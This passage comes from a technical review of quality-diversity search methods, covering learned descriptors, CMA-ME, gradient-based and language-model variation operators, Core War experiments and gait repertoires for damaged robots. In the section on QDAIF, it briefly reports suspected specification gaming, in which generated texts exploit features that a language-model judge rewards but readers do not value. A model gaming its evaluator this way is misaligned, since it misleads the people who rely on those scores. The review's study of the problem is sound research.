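D is distance and m is a margin chosen in advance. Suppose m is 1, and the current descriptors place the second solution 3 units from the first and the third solution 2 units from the first. The loss is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so training moves the second solution closer to the first and the third farther from it. The loss is 0 once the third is at least 1 unit farther from the first than the second is.

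Judgements about the poor solutions at the start of a search may not apply to the better ones found later. QDHF therefore keeps collecting judgements about new solutions from the archive and uses them to update the descriptor. A simpler version collects judgements only at the start.

In the two robot tests, a program supplied the "human" answers by comparing the true final positions, so it was possible to check how much of the true descriptor QDHF had recovered. The table gives QD-scores from 0 to 100, all measured with the true descriptor. It shows separate scores for everything found during the search and for the solutions left in the final archive.

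| Descriptor | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (best of four variants in each column) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF, asking only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the arm, QDHF clearly beat AURORA, and its final archive reached about three quarters of the score possible with the true descriptor. In the maze, it found nearly as much as the search with the true descriptor but kept only about half of it, no better than AURORA. Ding and colleagues emphasise the scores for everything the search found, but a user normally gets only the final archive.

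The third test used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce varied pictures. The similarity judgements came from DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgements of image similarity, instead of directly from people. In a blind survey with a sample of 50, 67% of responses rated QDHF's pictures as more varied, against 25% for pictures chosen from random samples by how well they matched the prompt. QDHF's pictures were also preferred overall, by 58% to 32%.

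*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method, developed at the same time as QDHF, that asks people which two of three behaviours are most alike and which two differ most. The paper reports better results than QDHF. It leaves open what to do when people disagree about which differences matter.

### Asking a language model

Some differences are easy to name but hard to compute, such as the difference between a romance and a horror story. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced QDAIF, which measures such differences with a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs during a search. For opinion writing, the researchers prompted the judge model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative. The probabilities of the two answers give a score that places the text in one of 20 cells. Equal steps in this score did not match equal changes in meaning,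 so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends of the scale. A similar yes-or-no question about quality gives the fitness.

For poems, GPT-4 instead assigned each poem one of five genres and one of five tones, and rated its quality from 1 to 10. It also wrote new poems by rewriting ones already in the archive. After 200 rounds, QDAIF had a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 independent poems and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem. However, a version of QDAIF that specified the genre and tone of each new poem did only about as well as asking GPT-4 for poems of randomly chosen genres and tones.

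The judge model's scores also favoured QDAIF more than human ratings did. In a blind study, co-authors and colleagues rated opinion pieces and stories. A QD-score computed from their ratings was 0.772 for QDAIF and 0.767 for repeated sampling from a fixed prompt, though the fixed prompt's texts had a higher average quality, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9. The judge model and a human rater chose the same category 73% of the time, as often as two humans agreed. Where both humans agreed, the judge model matched them 82% of the time. But among the texts that the judge model rated highest for quality, its scores no longer tracked human ratings. The researchers suspected specification gaming, in which texts contain features that the judge model rewards but readers don't value.

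QDAIF also needs someone to specify which differences to look for. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out that, in searches over sounds, trained classifiers can also inherit biases from their training data.

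A language model can also propose the descriptors. This is related to how some open-ended searches use models of what humans find interesting. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) gave GPT-4o a task in plain words and a list of quantities that the simulator could report. GPT-4o proposed four moments and four quantities to measure. For "grasp the mug", the moments included the first contact between gripper and mug, and the quantities included the gripper's position and orientation. Pairing each moment with each quantity gave 16 descriptors, each with its own grid. Every new motion competed in all 16 grids, so a motion that lost in one could survive in another. GPT-4o also wrote the fitness functions.

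The researchers compared this method with a single descriptor from the language model and with a single hand-written one, in five runs per task. They counted the distinct successful motions each found, using the hand-written descriptor to determine which motions were distinct. For the mug, the averages were 376 with 16 descriptors, 141 with one from the language model and 6 with the hand-written one. For opening a drawer, they were 334, 97 and 113, in the same order. On an easy task, turning a tap, all three found every distinct successful motion.

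The hand-written descriptors described the final behaviour well but gave the search little guidance. For the mug, the descriptor was the gripper's position at first contact, which doesn't distinguish between motions that never touch the mug. The runs also lasted only 50 generations, and Garrabé and colleagues expect that the hand-written descriptors would overtake the inferred ones on this measure in longer runs. They didn't test several hand-written descriptors together, so part of the inferred descriptors' advantage may come from having many grids rather than from the language model.

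### Habits that the descriptor leaves out

The simulator's list did not include how hard the gripper squeezes, so two grasps that differ only in force land in the same cell in all 16 grids. The archive keeps one of them by chance if force does not affect fitness, but it discards the gentler one if squeezing harder makes a grasp slightly fitter.

Suppose half of all candidates squeeze hard, a hard grasp always beats a gentle one, and 20 candidates land in each cell. A cell keeps a gentle grasp only if all 20 were gentle, which has a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. An archive of 1,000 cells would have 100% coverage, with grasps that approach the mug from every side, but almost certainly every one of them would crush a paper cup. The maths solvers with different writing styles are a real but harmless example of superficial variety.

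Learned descriptors can catch some differences that nobody listed. The best evidence comes from AURORA, which preserved different postures and puck routes when the hand-made descriptor measured only final positions. However, the recordings showed those differences, and the archived solutions already varied in them. A picture of the gripper's position would not show force. And if every archived grasp is hard, force is the same in all the recordings, so the autoencoder can rebuild them without encoding force in the descriptor. A person comparing three hard grasps would likewise have to judge them on something other than force.

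Learning the descriptor early, while solutions still vary, might help. QDHF's tests are weak evidence for this, because the program that answered the questions had been given the difference that mattered. People watching videos of grasps might not notice force at all. A judge model could look for a harmful habit that someone names, if the habit shows in the model's input. The 16 grids make the search less dependent on any one descriptor, but they all take their descriptors from the same list of quantities.

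Someone who suspects a habit and can measure it can easily add it to the descriptor. The archive will then keep gentle grasps alongside hard ones, and the user can choose between them. Removing the hard grasps takes a further step, such as penalising them in the fitness function or barring them from the archive. A search for failures in another system instead needs a descriptor that preserves as many kinds of harmful behaviour as possible.

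## How new candidates are produced: mutation, gradients and language models

The variation operator generates the solutions that compete for places in an archive, and the descriptor determines which of them the archive keeps apart. Random mutation, which adds a small random number to each parameter of an elite, works for a gait controller with a few dozen parameters. It makes little progress on a neural network with about 20,000 parameters, which a controller for a simulated walker may have. Researchers have replaced it with operators that use more information, such as where the other elites are, which candidates improved the archive, or in which direction fitness and behaviour change. For programs, the operator can be a language model trained on code written by others.

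### Why random mutation fails in large networks

A policy's fitness rises fastest when its parameters move in one particular direction. A random step of length 1 typically moves them about 1/√n along that direction, forwards or backwards, where n is the number of parameters. This distance is 0.71 for 2 parameters but 0.007 for 20,000, so in the larger network nearly all of the step changes the policy in other ways, and many of those changes spoil a gait that already works. Smaller steps do less damage but also make less progress.

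Behaviour can be just as hard to change. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) uses a test problem whose descriptor is two sums, each over half of the parameters. Random changes to many parameters largely cancel out in a sum. At the mutation size that worked best, a mutation typically moves each sum by 1.5% of its range with 20 parameters and by 0.7% with 100. With 20,000 parameters, it would be 0.05%. In the experiments, MAP-Elites filled 40% of the cells with 20 parameters but 16% with 100.

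*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that plain MAP-Elites has not worked well for directly searching the parameters of neural policies. Indirect encodings, which generate the network from a smaller set of numbers, do scale to large policies.

### Using the archive as a guide

The archive itself contains some information about where to look. An operator that Vassiliades and Mouret introduced in 2018 picks two random elites, x₁ and x₂, and takes a step along the line between them as well as a small random step:

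x′ = x₁ + σ₁ε + σ₂z(x₂ − x₁)

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, z is a single random number, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the sizes of the two steps. The operator helps if elites with different behaviours have similar parameters, because other good solutions are then likely to lie along the line.

CMA-ME, the method of Fontaine and colleagues, also learns from which candidates succeed. It builds on CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by fitness, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. If raising two parameters together produces good candidates, later batches will more often raise both. CMA-ME updates the distribution in the same way but ranks candidates by how much they improve the archive. Candidates that fill an empty cell come first, ordered by fitness. Those that replace an elite come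 next, ordered by how much they improve on its fitness.

Suppose a batch contains these five candidates:

| Candidate | Fitness | Current elite in its cell | Rank in CMA-ES | Rank in CMA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 | not used |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.50 | none | 4 | 1 |
| E | 0.30 | none | 5 | 2 |

CMA-ES moves towards A, which adds nothing to the archive, while CMA-ME moves towards D and E. Once their part of the descriptor space fills up, candidates there stop ranking highly and the search moves elsewhere. CMA-ME runs several of these searches, called emitters, side by side with a shared archive. If nothing in an emitter's batch changes the archive, the emitter restarts from a random elite.

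On the test problems with 100 parameters, this kind of emitter had a QD-score 42% higher than that of MAP-Elites on one function and 80% higher on the other. Plain CMA-ES still found the best single solution in three of four settings. In the fourth, it had too few generations to finish because the batches were large.

The result was different in the card game Hearthstone, where a small network with 104 parameters scored possible moves. The descriptors were the average number of cards in hand and the average length of a game. Each method tried 50,000 networks per run and played 200 games with each. CMA-ME's best network won 64% of its games, compared with 49% for MAP-Elites and 43% for CMA-ES. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that the fitness function was deceptive, because aggressive play wins a few games early on, while learning to control the board helps only later.

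An emitter can also pursue other goals, such as high fitness alone or movement in a random direction through the descriptor space. Cully (2021), in *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites*, lets the search choose among four types as it goes. The rule comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. It picks the emitters with the highest values of:

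R + ζ√(log t / N)

R is the share of an emitter's recent candidates that entered the archive, t is the number of choices so far, N is the number of times the rule has chosen this emitter, and ζ sets the weight of the second term, which makes the rule more likely to choose emitters it has rarely tried. On six tasks with 36 to 100 parameters, the mixture matched or beat every method it was compared with.

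These methods do not scale easily to large networks. CMA-ES stores a number for every pair of parameters, so a network with 20,000 parameters requires 400 million numbers. In one set of experiments on walking robots, CMA-ME could not finish its million trial runs in three days on 32 processor cores.

### Adding gradients from reinforcement learning

A gradient measures how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower some quantity. The simulator does not supply the gradient of a robot's fitness, but reinforcement learning can estimate it. A trial run of 1,000 steps produces one fitness value but 1,000 records of what the robot sensed, what it did and the reward it received. MAP-Elites discards those records, whereas PGA-MAP-Elites, which Nilsson and Cully introduced in 2021, stores them and uses them to train a critic, a second neural network that predicts the total future reward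 of an action in a given situation. The algorithm improves a policy by adjusting its parameters to increase the reward the critic predicts for its actions.

*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) tested the method on four simulated robots, each controlled by a network with about 20,000 parameters. Each round produced 100 candidates. Fifty came from the line operator above, 49 came from gradient steps on random elites, and one was a copy of the policy trained alongside the critic. The archive worked as in ordinary MAP-Elites.

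Across 20 runs per task, PGA-MAP-Elites had a higher QD-score than every other method tested. When the researchers removed the gradient steps, the QD-score fell by about an order of magnitude. Removing the mutations instead also lowered the score significantly. Mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% mutation performed about equally well.

Early in the search, mutation and gradient steps added similar numbers of solutions to the archive. Later, the gradient steps added almost nothing, while mutation kept finding new behaviours. This suggests that the gradients lead the search to the region of parameter space that contains working gaits, and mutation then explores that region. Gradient-trained policies also scored more consistently when the researchers reran them, so fewer of them had entered the archive because of a lucky evaluation.

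The critic does not take descriptors into account, however, so its gradient pushes every policy towards higher reward, whatever behaviour that produces. The method with 512 altered copies, described earlier as a remedy for lucky solutions, estimates gradients without a critic and uses some of its emitters to search for novelty. On a four-legged robot, Flageat and colleagues found that this method covered more behaviours than PGA-MAP-Elites and had a higher QD-score, but its best policy was slower. When the task included a deceptive trap, only this method got the robot round it.

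### Gradients for behaviour as well as fitness

If gradients are available for the descriptor too, the search can choose which way to change behaviour. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, replace random mutation with this step:

θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f(θ) + c₁∇m₁(θ) + … + cₖ∇mₖ(θ)

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest, and ∇m₁ to ∇mₖ do the same for the k numbers in the descriptor. The algorithm scales every gradient to length 1 and draws the weights c₀ to cₖ at random. The fitness weight c₀ is always positive, so that part of the step moves towards higher fitness, while the other weights can raise or lower each descriptor value.

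Take a solution with two parameters, θ = (1, 2), and one descriptor value. The fitness gradient is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) after scaling, and the descriptor gradient is (5, 0), which becomes (1, 0). If the random weights are c₀ = 0.5 and c₁ = −0.5, the new solution is:

θ′ = (1, 2) + 0.5 · (0.6, 0.8) − 0.5 · (1, 0) = (0.8, 2.4)

To a first approximation, fitness changes by 3 · (−0.2) + 4 · 0.4 = 1, and the descriptor by 5 · (−0.2) = −1. If c₁, the weight on the descriptor, were +0.5, the solution would move to (1.8, 2.4), and fitness and the descriptor would both rise by about 4. The same elite can therefore produce fitter candidates with either lower or higher descriptor values. A large enough negative weight would lower fitness, but the candidate could still fill an empty cell.

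A second version uses CMA-ES to learn which weights improve the archive most. With a two-number descriptor, it adapts a distribution over only three weights, even if the network has millions of parameters. This avoids the problem that made CMA-ME impractical for large networks.

Exact gradients are available when neural networks compute both the fitness and the descriptor, as when one network generates images and others score them. For a walking robot, the gradients again have to be estimated. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) presents PPGA, which estimates them with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from many simulations running in parallel and limits how far each update can change the policy.

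The usual descriptor, the share of time each foot touches the ground, is known only at the end of a run. During training, PPGA replaces it with a reward of 1 for every time step in which the foot is on the ground. It copies the current policy once for fitness and once for each foot, and trains each copy briefly on its own reward. It uses the difference between each trained copy and the original as a gradient. PPGA then produces new candidates from randomly weighted combinations of these differences, tests them and adds the good ones to the archive. It next trains the current policy for several steps on a mixture of the rewards, weighted for the largest expected improvement to the archive, and repeats the process from the resulting policy.

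Batra and colleagues compared PPGA with four other methods on four simulated robots. On the hardest, a humanoid, PPGA's best policy earned more than four times as much reward as any competitor's. PPGA also had the best single policy on the other three robots, and kept that lead when the researchers ran each archived policy 50 more times. On the four-legged robot, some competitors had higher coverage. When the researchers replaced PPO with TD3, which PGA-MAP-Elites is based on, the search found no good humanoid policy. It still reached 100% coverage because its policies had become so random that they landed in distant cells by chance.

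### Does diversity cost peak performance?

In the experiments on PGA-MAP-Elites, the best policy in the archive matched TD3's best on two robots and beat it on the other two, with the same number of trial runs. Batra and colleagues likewise report that PPGA's best policies equalled those from ordinary PPO. In these experiments, producing a whole archive did not reduce the performance of the best policy.

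A newer comparison is less favourable to archive methods. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* gave several of them about as many simulation steps as 32 independent PPO runs combined, roughly two billion (PPGA used a third more). The independent runs produced strong policies that all behaved alike. The archive methods covered many behaviours, but most of their policies were weaker, probably because they divided the budget among thousands of cells. On the four-legged robot, even the best policy from many of the archive methods was much weaker than the best one from the independent runs.

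The same researchers' own method, RePPO, which produced the diverse Seaquest policies described earlier, needs no archive. It starts from a score for the whole group:

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

The first sum adds the fitness of all policies. The second sum covers every pair of policies and subtracts more when both have high fitness and their descriptors, bᵢ and bⱼ, are close together compared with ℓ. Two policies that each have a fitness of 1 get a combined score of almost 2 if they behave very differently and 1 if they behave identically.

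Training policies to maximise this exact score sometimes taught those in crowded groups to perform badly, and they could not easily recover. For example, four identical policies with a fitness of 1 score 4 − 6 = −2, and improving one of them lowers the score further. RePPO therefore always gives fitness its full weight and adds a limited push away from nearby policies. This push lowered the group's average fitness because some policies adopted slower gaits, but the best policy's fitness stayed close to that of the best independent policy. On the humanoid, RePPO's 32 policies were about twice as diverse as any of the archives, measured by the effective number of distinct behaviours. The researchers still recommend archives for anyone who wants to cover the whole descriptor space.

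These studies differ in simulators, budgets and training methods, and each group tested a method it had developed or helped to develop. In all of them, large networks needed strong gradients to reach good peak performance. Whether keeping an archive lowers that peak seems to depend on how much training each policy still gets. The average solution in an archive is almost certain to be worse, because the archive is designed to keep a slow gait when no better one has been found for its cell.

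### Language models as variation operators

Random mutation is even less suited to programs than to neural networks. Changing one character of a program usually stops it from running, and gradients do not exist for most code. A language model can instead read the parent program and write a modified version that probably still works. The prompt typically contains the parent, its score, a description of the task and an instruction to improve the program. The rest of the search can stay the same, with a separate program running each candidate and measuring its fitness.

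Evolution through Large Models (2022), by Lehman, Stanley and others, introduced the use of a language model to mutate candidates. The model edited Python programs that built two-dimensional walking creatures. It replaced only the mutation step, and the archive was still an ordinary MAP-Elites grid, with each creature's width, height and mass as the descriptor.

Later systems for mathematics and programming kept the language model but often changed the archive:

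- FunSearch (2023), from Google DeepMind, searches for short programs that solve mathematical problems, and found larger solutions than previously known to one problem in combinatorics. It divides its programs among separate populations, called islands, and regularly replaces the weakest islands with copies of programs from the stronger ones. Within an island, it groups programs that have the same scores on the test inputs. These groups preserve some variety, but there is no grid of behaviours with one elite per cell.
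- AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, edits larger programs and can work on whole files. Its database of past programs, from which it draws parents and examples for the prompt, combines ideas from MAP-Elites and from islands. LORIA counts it among the uses of MAP-Elites, but Google's 2025 description does not specify the descriptors or the cells.
- ShinkaEvolve (2025), from the company Sakana AI, aims to need fewer trial programs. It keeps an archive of limited size, spread over islands, and rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones before testing them. It also uses a bandit rule to choose among several language models, much as Cully's method chooses among emitters. Its archive is not a MAP-Elites grid either.

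The word "archive" therefore refers to quite different things in this literature. The success of one of these systems is evidence for combining a language model with automatic testing and a memory of earlier programs, but not necessarily for keeping the best solution of each behavioural kind.

The language model also biases the search, because it has learned to write some kinds of program more readily than others. The kinds it rarely writes can remain permanently missing from the archive. Random mutation is inefficient, but it is not biased towards the styles in a particular set of training data.

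### Programs that fight each other

Core War, a programming game from the 1980s, shows clearly how such a search behaves. Two or more short programs, called warriors, run in the same circular memory, and each tries to crash the others by overwriting their instructions. In the experiments below, the memory holds 8,000 instructions and a battle lasts up to 80,000 cycles.

Digital Red Queen (2026), by Kumar and colleagues, uses a language model to write and modify warriors, and a true MAP-Elites grid to store them. One dimension of the grid is program length multiplied by survival time, and the other is the share of memory the program touches. The fittest warrior from each round of the search becomes an opponent in later rounds, so the test keeps getting harder. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting just to hold their place against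 competitors.

A warrior's fitness is higher if it outlives the others. A battle between N warriors is worth N points, divided equally among the time steps, and the warriors alive at each step split that step's points equally. If three of four warriors die at the halfway point, the survivor gets 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 points and the others get 0.5 each.

Over successive rounds, the warriors performed better against human-written programs they had not faced during the search. Independent runs also became more alike in behaviour, although nothing in the method required this. A grid maintains variety within a round but does not stop separate searches from moving towards the same general strategy.

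In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested whether a mixture of language models would do better than one. They ran the same algorithm with one model making 250 calls per round, with four copies of a model making 62 calls each, and with four different models making 62 calls each. In the two group conditions, each model filled its own archive and sent its champion to the others at the end of each round. The others added it to their opponents, and also to their archives if the champion's cell was empty.

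The table shows the largest share of a fixed set of human-written warriors that a champion beat or tied with:

| Model | Alone | Four copies | In the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 | 0.538 | 0.700 |

Every model did best in the mixture, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mixture was only 0.025 better than four copies, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

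The evidence for greater variety is stronger. In the mixture, 42% to 48% of the champions that a search received landed in a cell it had not filled. With four copies of the same model, the range was 9% to 35%. After Donaghy and Rastogi merged the four archives in each group, the mixture covered 80.6% of the cells, compared with 63.0% for one model alone and 59.0% for four copies. Different models seem to fill different regions, and running more copies of one model did not increase coverage.

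The QD-scores are harder to interpret. The results table gives 45.9 for the mixture, 29.9 for four copies and 20.5 for a single model, but according to the caption of a chart of the same measure, the four copies scored highest through the final round. Fitness also depends on the opponents, and each search builds up its own set of them, so the scores may not be on the same scale. The table gives one figure for all four models working alone and one for all the groups of copies, so it doesn't show whether the mixture's archive was better than one filled by four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model.

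### Comparisons at an equal budget

All the conditions in that experiment used MAP-Elites, so it did not measure what the archive contributes. Measuring that requires comparing the search with a simpler method, such as repeated sampling, which uses the same number of calls to ask the language model for fresh solutions and keeps the best. Repeated sampling can work surprisingly well. If each fresh attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 250 attempts have a 92% chance of solving it at least once, so an evolutionary search's success within 250 calls is very weak evidence that it is better than repeated sampling.

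Evolution should help more when a solution takes several steps. Suppose a program needs ten successive improvements, and the model finds the next one in one call out of ten. If the improvements are independent, the model would write the finished program in a single call about once in ten billion tries. A search that keeps each improvement and builds on it would need about 100 calls.

That simple search does not need an archive. If MAP-Elites holds 50 elites and picks parents at random, it modifies the most advanced program only once in 50 calls on average, so the same ten improvements take about 5,000 calls. The archive is worth the delay only if the most advanced program is often a dead end, as in the deceptive maze, or if the user also wants the other programs.

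Published comparisons have had mixed results so far. AlphaEvolve's developers tested their system without evolution by repeatedly giving the language model the same starting program. The full system did better at finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on a problem about packing spheres. This supports building on earlier programs, but they removed the whole memory of earlier programs at once, so the test doesn't show whether a grid of behaviours is better than a short list of the highest scorers.

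In the poetry experiment described earlier, by contrast, asking GPT-4 for random genres and tones did about as well as a search that specified them. When a user can ask for each kind of solution, prompting provides much of the benefit of an archive. This is harder in Core War, because nobody can tell how much memory a warrior will access until it has run.

Searches that make the same number of calls can also cost different amounts. A call to a large model may cost many times as much as a call to a small one, and a prompt that contains a long parent program costs more than a request for a new program. In Core War, the mixture of models made almost exactly as many calls as a single model, but calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have different prices. To isolate the archive's effect, an experiment would have to fix the models, the spending and the number of tests, and change only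 how the search stores programs and chooses parents.

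## What a collection of diverse policies can be used for

A robot or an engineer can use a finished archive of policies as a repertoire, picking whichever policy suits the situation. The best-known use is damage recovery. When a six-legged robot breaks a leg, its usual gait tends to fail, and it can't run millions of new trials in the field, but it can try a few of the gaits already in its archive.

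### Walking again after damage

Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret built such a system for *Robots that can adapt like animals*, published in *Nature* in 2015. They ran MAP-Elites in a simulator of the undamaged robot, using the leg-contact descriptor introduced earlier. Each search took 40 million trial runs and about two weeks on a multi-core computer, and filled roughly 13,000 of the 15,625 cells. Each robot design needs only one such search.

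The distances from the simulator serve as predictions for the real robot, but many of them are badly wrong once it is damaged. The recovery algorithm corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait a predicted performance and an uncertainty. Such a model normally starts by assuming that all options are equally good. This one starts from the simulated performance P(x) of each gait x and models only the difference between simulation and reality. After a test of one gait, χ, the prediction for any gait x is approximately:

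μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, χ) · [measured distance of χ − P(χ)]

Here k(x, χ) is the similarity of the two gaits. It is 1 if their descriptors are identical and falls towards 0 as the descriptors move apart. After several tests, the model combines all the errors and allows for overlap between tests of similar gaits. Each test also lowers the uncertainty σ(x) of the gaits near it. The robot then tries the gait with the highest value of:

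μ(x) + κσ(x)

A larger κ makes it try more unfamiliar gaits. The researchers set κ to 0.05, so predicted performance mattered most.

Suppose the archive holds three gaits, A, B and C. Gait B differs from A by a quarter in the time one leg spends on the ground, and gait C differs from A by a half for each of four legs. The similarities below follow from the experiment's settings. The robot tries A first because A went farthest in simulation, but with a broken leg the robot covers only 0.4 metres.

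| Gait | Simulated distance | Similarity to A | Prediction after testing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 m | 1 | 0.4 m |
| B | 1.5 m | 0.75 | 0.6 m |
| C | 1.3 m | 0.06 | 1.2 m |

One failed trial has also lowered B's predicted distance, so the robot tries C next. It stops searching when its best measured distance is at least 90% of the highest distance now predicted for any gait. If C covers 1.1 metres, the search ends. Predictions usually fall during the tests, so the distance needed to stop falls too. The search also ends after 20 trials, a limit the real robot reached in only 2 of 240 runs.

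Those runs covered six conditions, with eight separately built archives and five runs per archive. The table compares the median walking speeds with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
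| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift leg repair | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four damage conditions, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to adapt, without having to identify what was broken. The same method let an eight-jointed robot arm drop a ball into a bin despite 14 kinds of joint damage, usually after fewer than 10 trials.

The archive was essential, because the same kind of statistical search found no working gait when it was run directly on the gait's 36 parameters. The choice of descriptor mattered much less, and even six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63 gave similar results. This is probably because an archive of thousands of gaits contains some that spare the broken leg, whatever the descriptor.

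### Recovery without a simulator or a restart

The method relies on a simulator that resembles the robot. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, instead built a repertoire on a real four-legged robot from five hours of data. Their method, URSA, trains a single network to perform many gaits and learns the descriptor from the robot's joint angles and posture. It also trains a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, so much of the training can take place inside the model.

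Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with a method that learns one gait and another that learns eight, all required to be nearly as good as the best. URSA did best in 5 of 9 simulated damage cases and 3 of 5 real ones, though the real tests had only two runs each. When the simulated robot lost the use of whole legs, the eight near-best gaits worked better than URSA's much larger repertoire. They suggest this is partly because gaits produced by a single network can rely on the same legs.

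A gait that works for a second may fail soon afterwards. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) studied this problem on a simulated six-legged robot. The robot was not reset between trials, so each trial began in whatever pose the last one had left. Kim first ran gaits repeatedly on damaged simulated robots and trained a model to predict how well each gait would keep working. After new damage, the robot tested up to ten gaits for 0.75 to 1.5 seconds each.

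Over 108 tasks with missing, broken or locked legs, the final gait scored 0.106 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with a method modelled on the 2015 one, and very poor final gaits were 28 percentage points less common. The gain over not adapting at all was only 0.086, so the method modelled on the 2015 one performed slightly worse, on average, than no adaptation.

This comparison is weak evidence about the original system, which chose from thousands of gaits, because Kim's robot had only 24, all variations on one gait that worked well on an intact robot. Kim's model also had data from damaged robots, which the comparison method lacked. A more useful finding is that caution was the clearest cause of the improvement in development tests. Kim's rule subtracts uncertainty from a gait's score, whereas the 2015 rule adds it.

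Other recent work uses no repertoire. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) presents a method that searches for a new gait using a model of the robot's own body. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) provides a benchmark in which soft robots with unfamiliar bodies have nine trials to recover and no stored gaits. Such results provide a baseline that a repertoire must outperform to be worth building.

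### Insurance against changed conditions

Damage is one way in which conditions can differ from those in training. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, prepare for such changes without simulating any of them. Their method, SMERL, trains several policies in a single environment and rewards each for visiting situations that the others don't. Its total reward is:

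reward = r + α · [log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

Here r is the ordinary reward for the task and z is the policy's number. A second network estimates q(z|s), the probability that policy z produced the situation s, while p(z) is the probability of guessing the policy correctly at random. With five policies, p(z) is 0.2. If the network assigns 90% probability to the correct policy, the term in brackets is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. If its estimate is no better than chance, the term is 0. SMERL gives a policy this bonus only while its total task reward is close to the best known, so a policy that behaves differently but does the task poorly gets no bonus.

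Kumar and colleagues tested the policies on three simulated robots facing obstacles, sudden pushes or failing motors. They ran each of the five policies once in the changed environment and kept the best. The chosen policy was at least as robust as one from ordinary training in every type of test. The table gives the five policies' scores for one running robot under pushes of different strengths. Scores closer to zero are better.

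| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 3 was the worst without a push and by far the best at a force of 500. An engineer who kept only the best policy from training would have discarded Policy 3. All five policies failed at a force of 900.

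The theory behind SMERL covers only changes where the best policy for the new environment is also nearly the best in the old one and moves the same way in both. A blocked path with a slightly longer way round meets these conditions. The loss of a leg may not, since the best gait for the damaged robot could be a poor one for a healthy robot. MAP-Elites keeps such gaits and SMERL doesn't, so one would expect archives to do better after severe damage. URSA's results after leg failures suggest the opposite, but the methods also differed in other ways.

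### Partners for agents that must cooperate with strangers

Conditions can also change when an agent has to work with a new partner. In the card game Hanabi, players build stacks of cards together for a score of up to 25. They see everyone's cards except their own and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. Regular partners develop conventions, such as which card a hint refers to, that a stranger may not share. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, cite agents that score over 20 with copies of themselves but close to zero with separately trained versions of the same agent.

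One study used MAP-Elites to produce a varied set of partners for a cooperative card game. Each player was a list of 15 rules, and its fitness was its average score when playing with a copy of itself. The descriptor measured how often the player gave a hint when it could and how much it knew about the cards it played. Three searches each filled about 310 of 400 cells. The best players scored around 20 with their copies, and the average was 10.

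Canaan and colleagues then identified a specialist for each cell, the player in the archive that worked best with that cell's partner, and a generalist, the player with the highest average score across all partners. With partners from the same archive, a player that was told its partner's cell and used the matching specialist scored 12.99, while the generalist scored 12.25. A player that had to estimate the cell during the game scored 10.37, which was worse than using the generalist with every partner.

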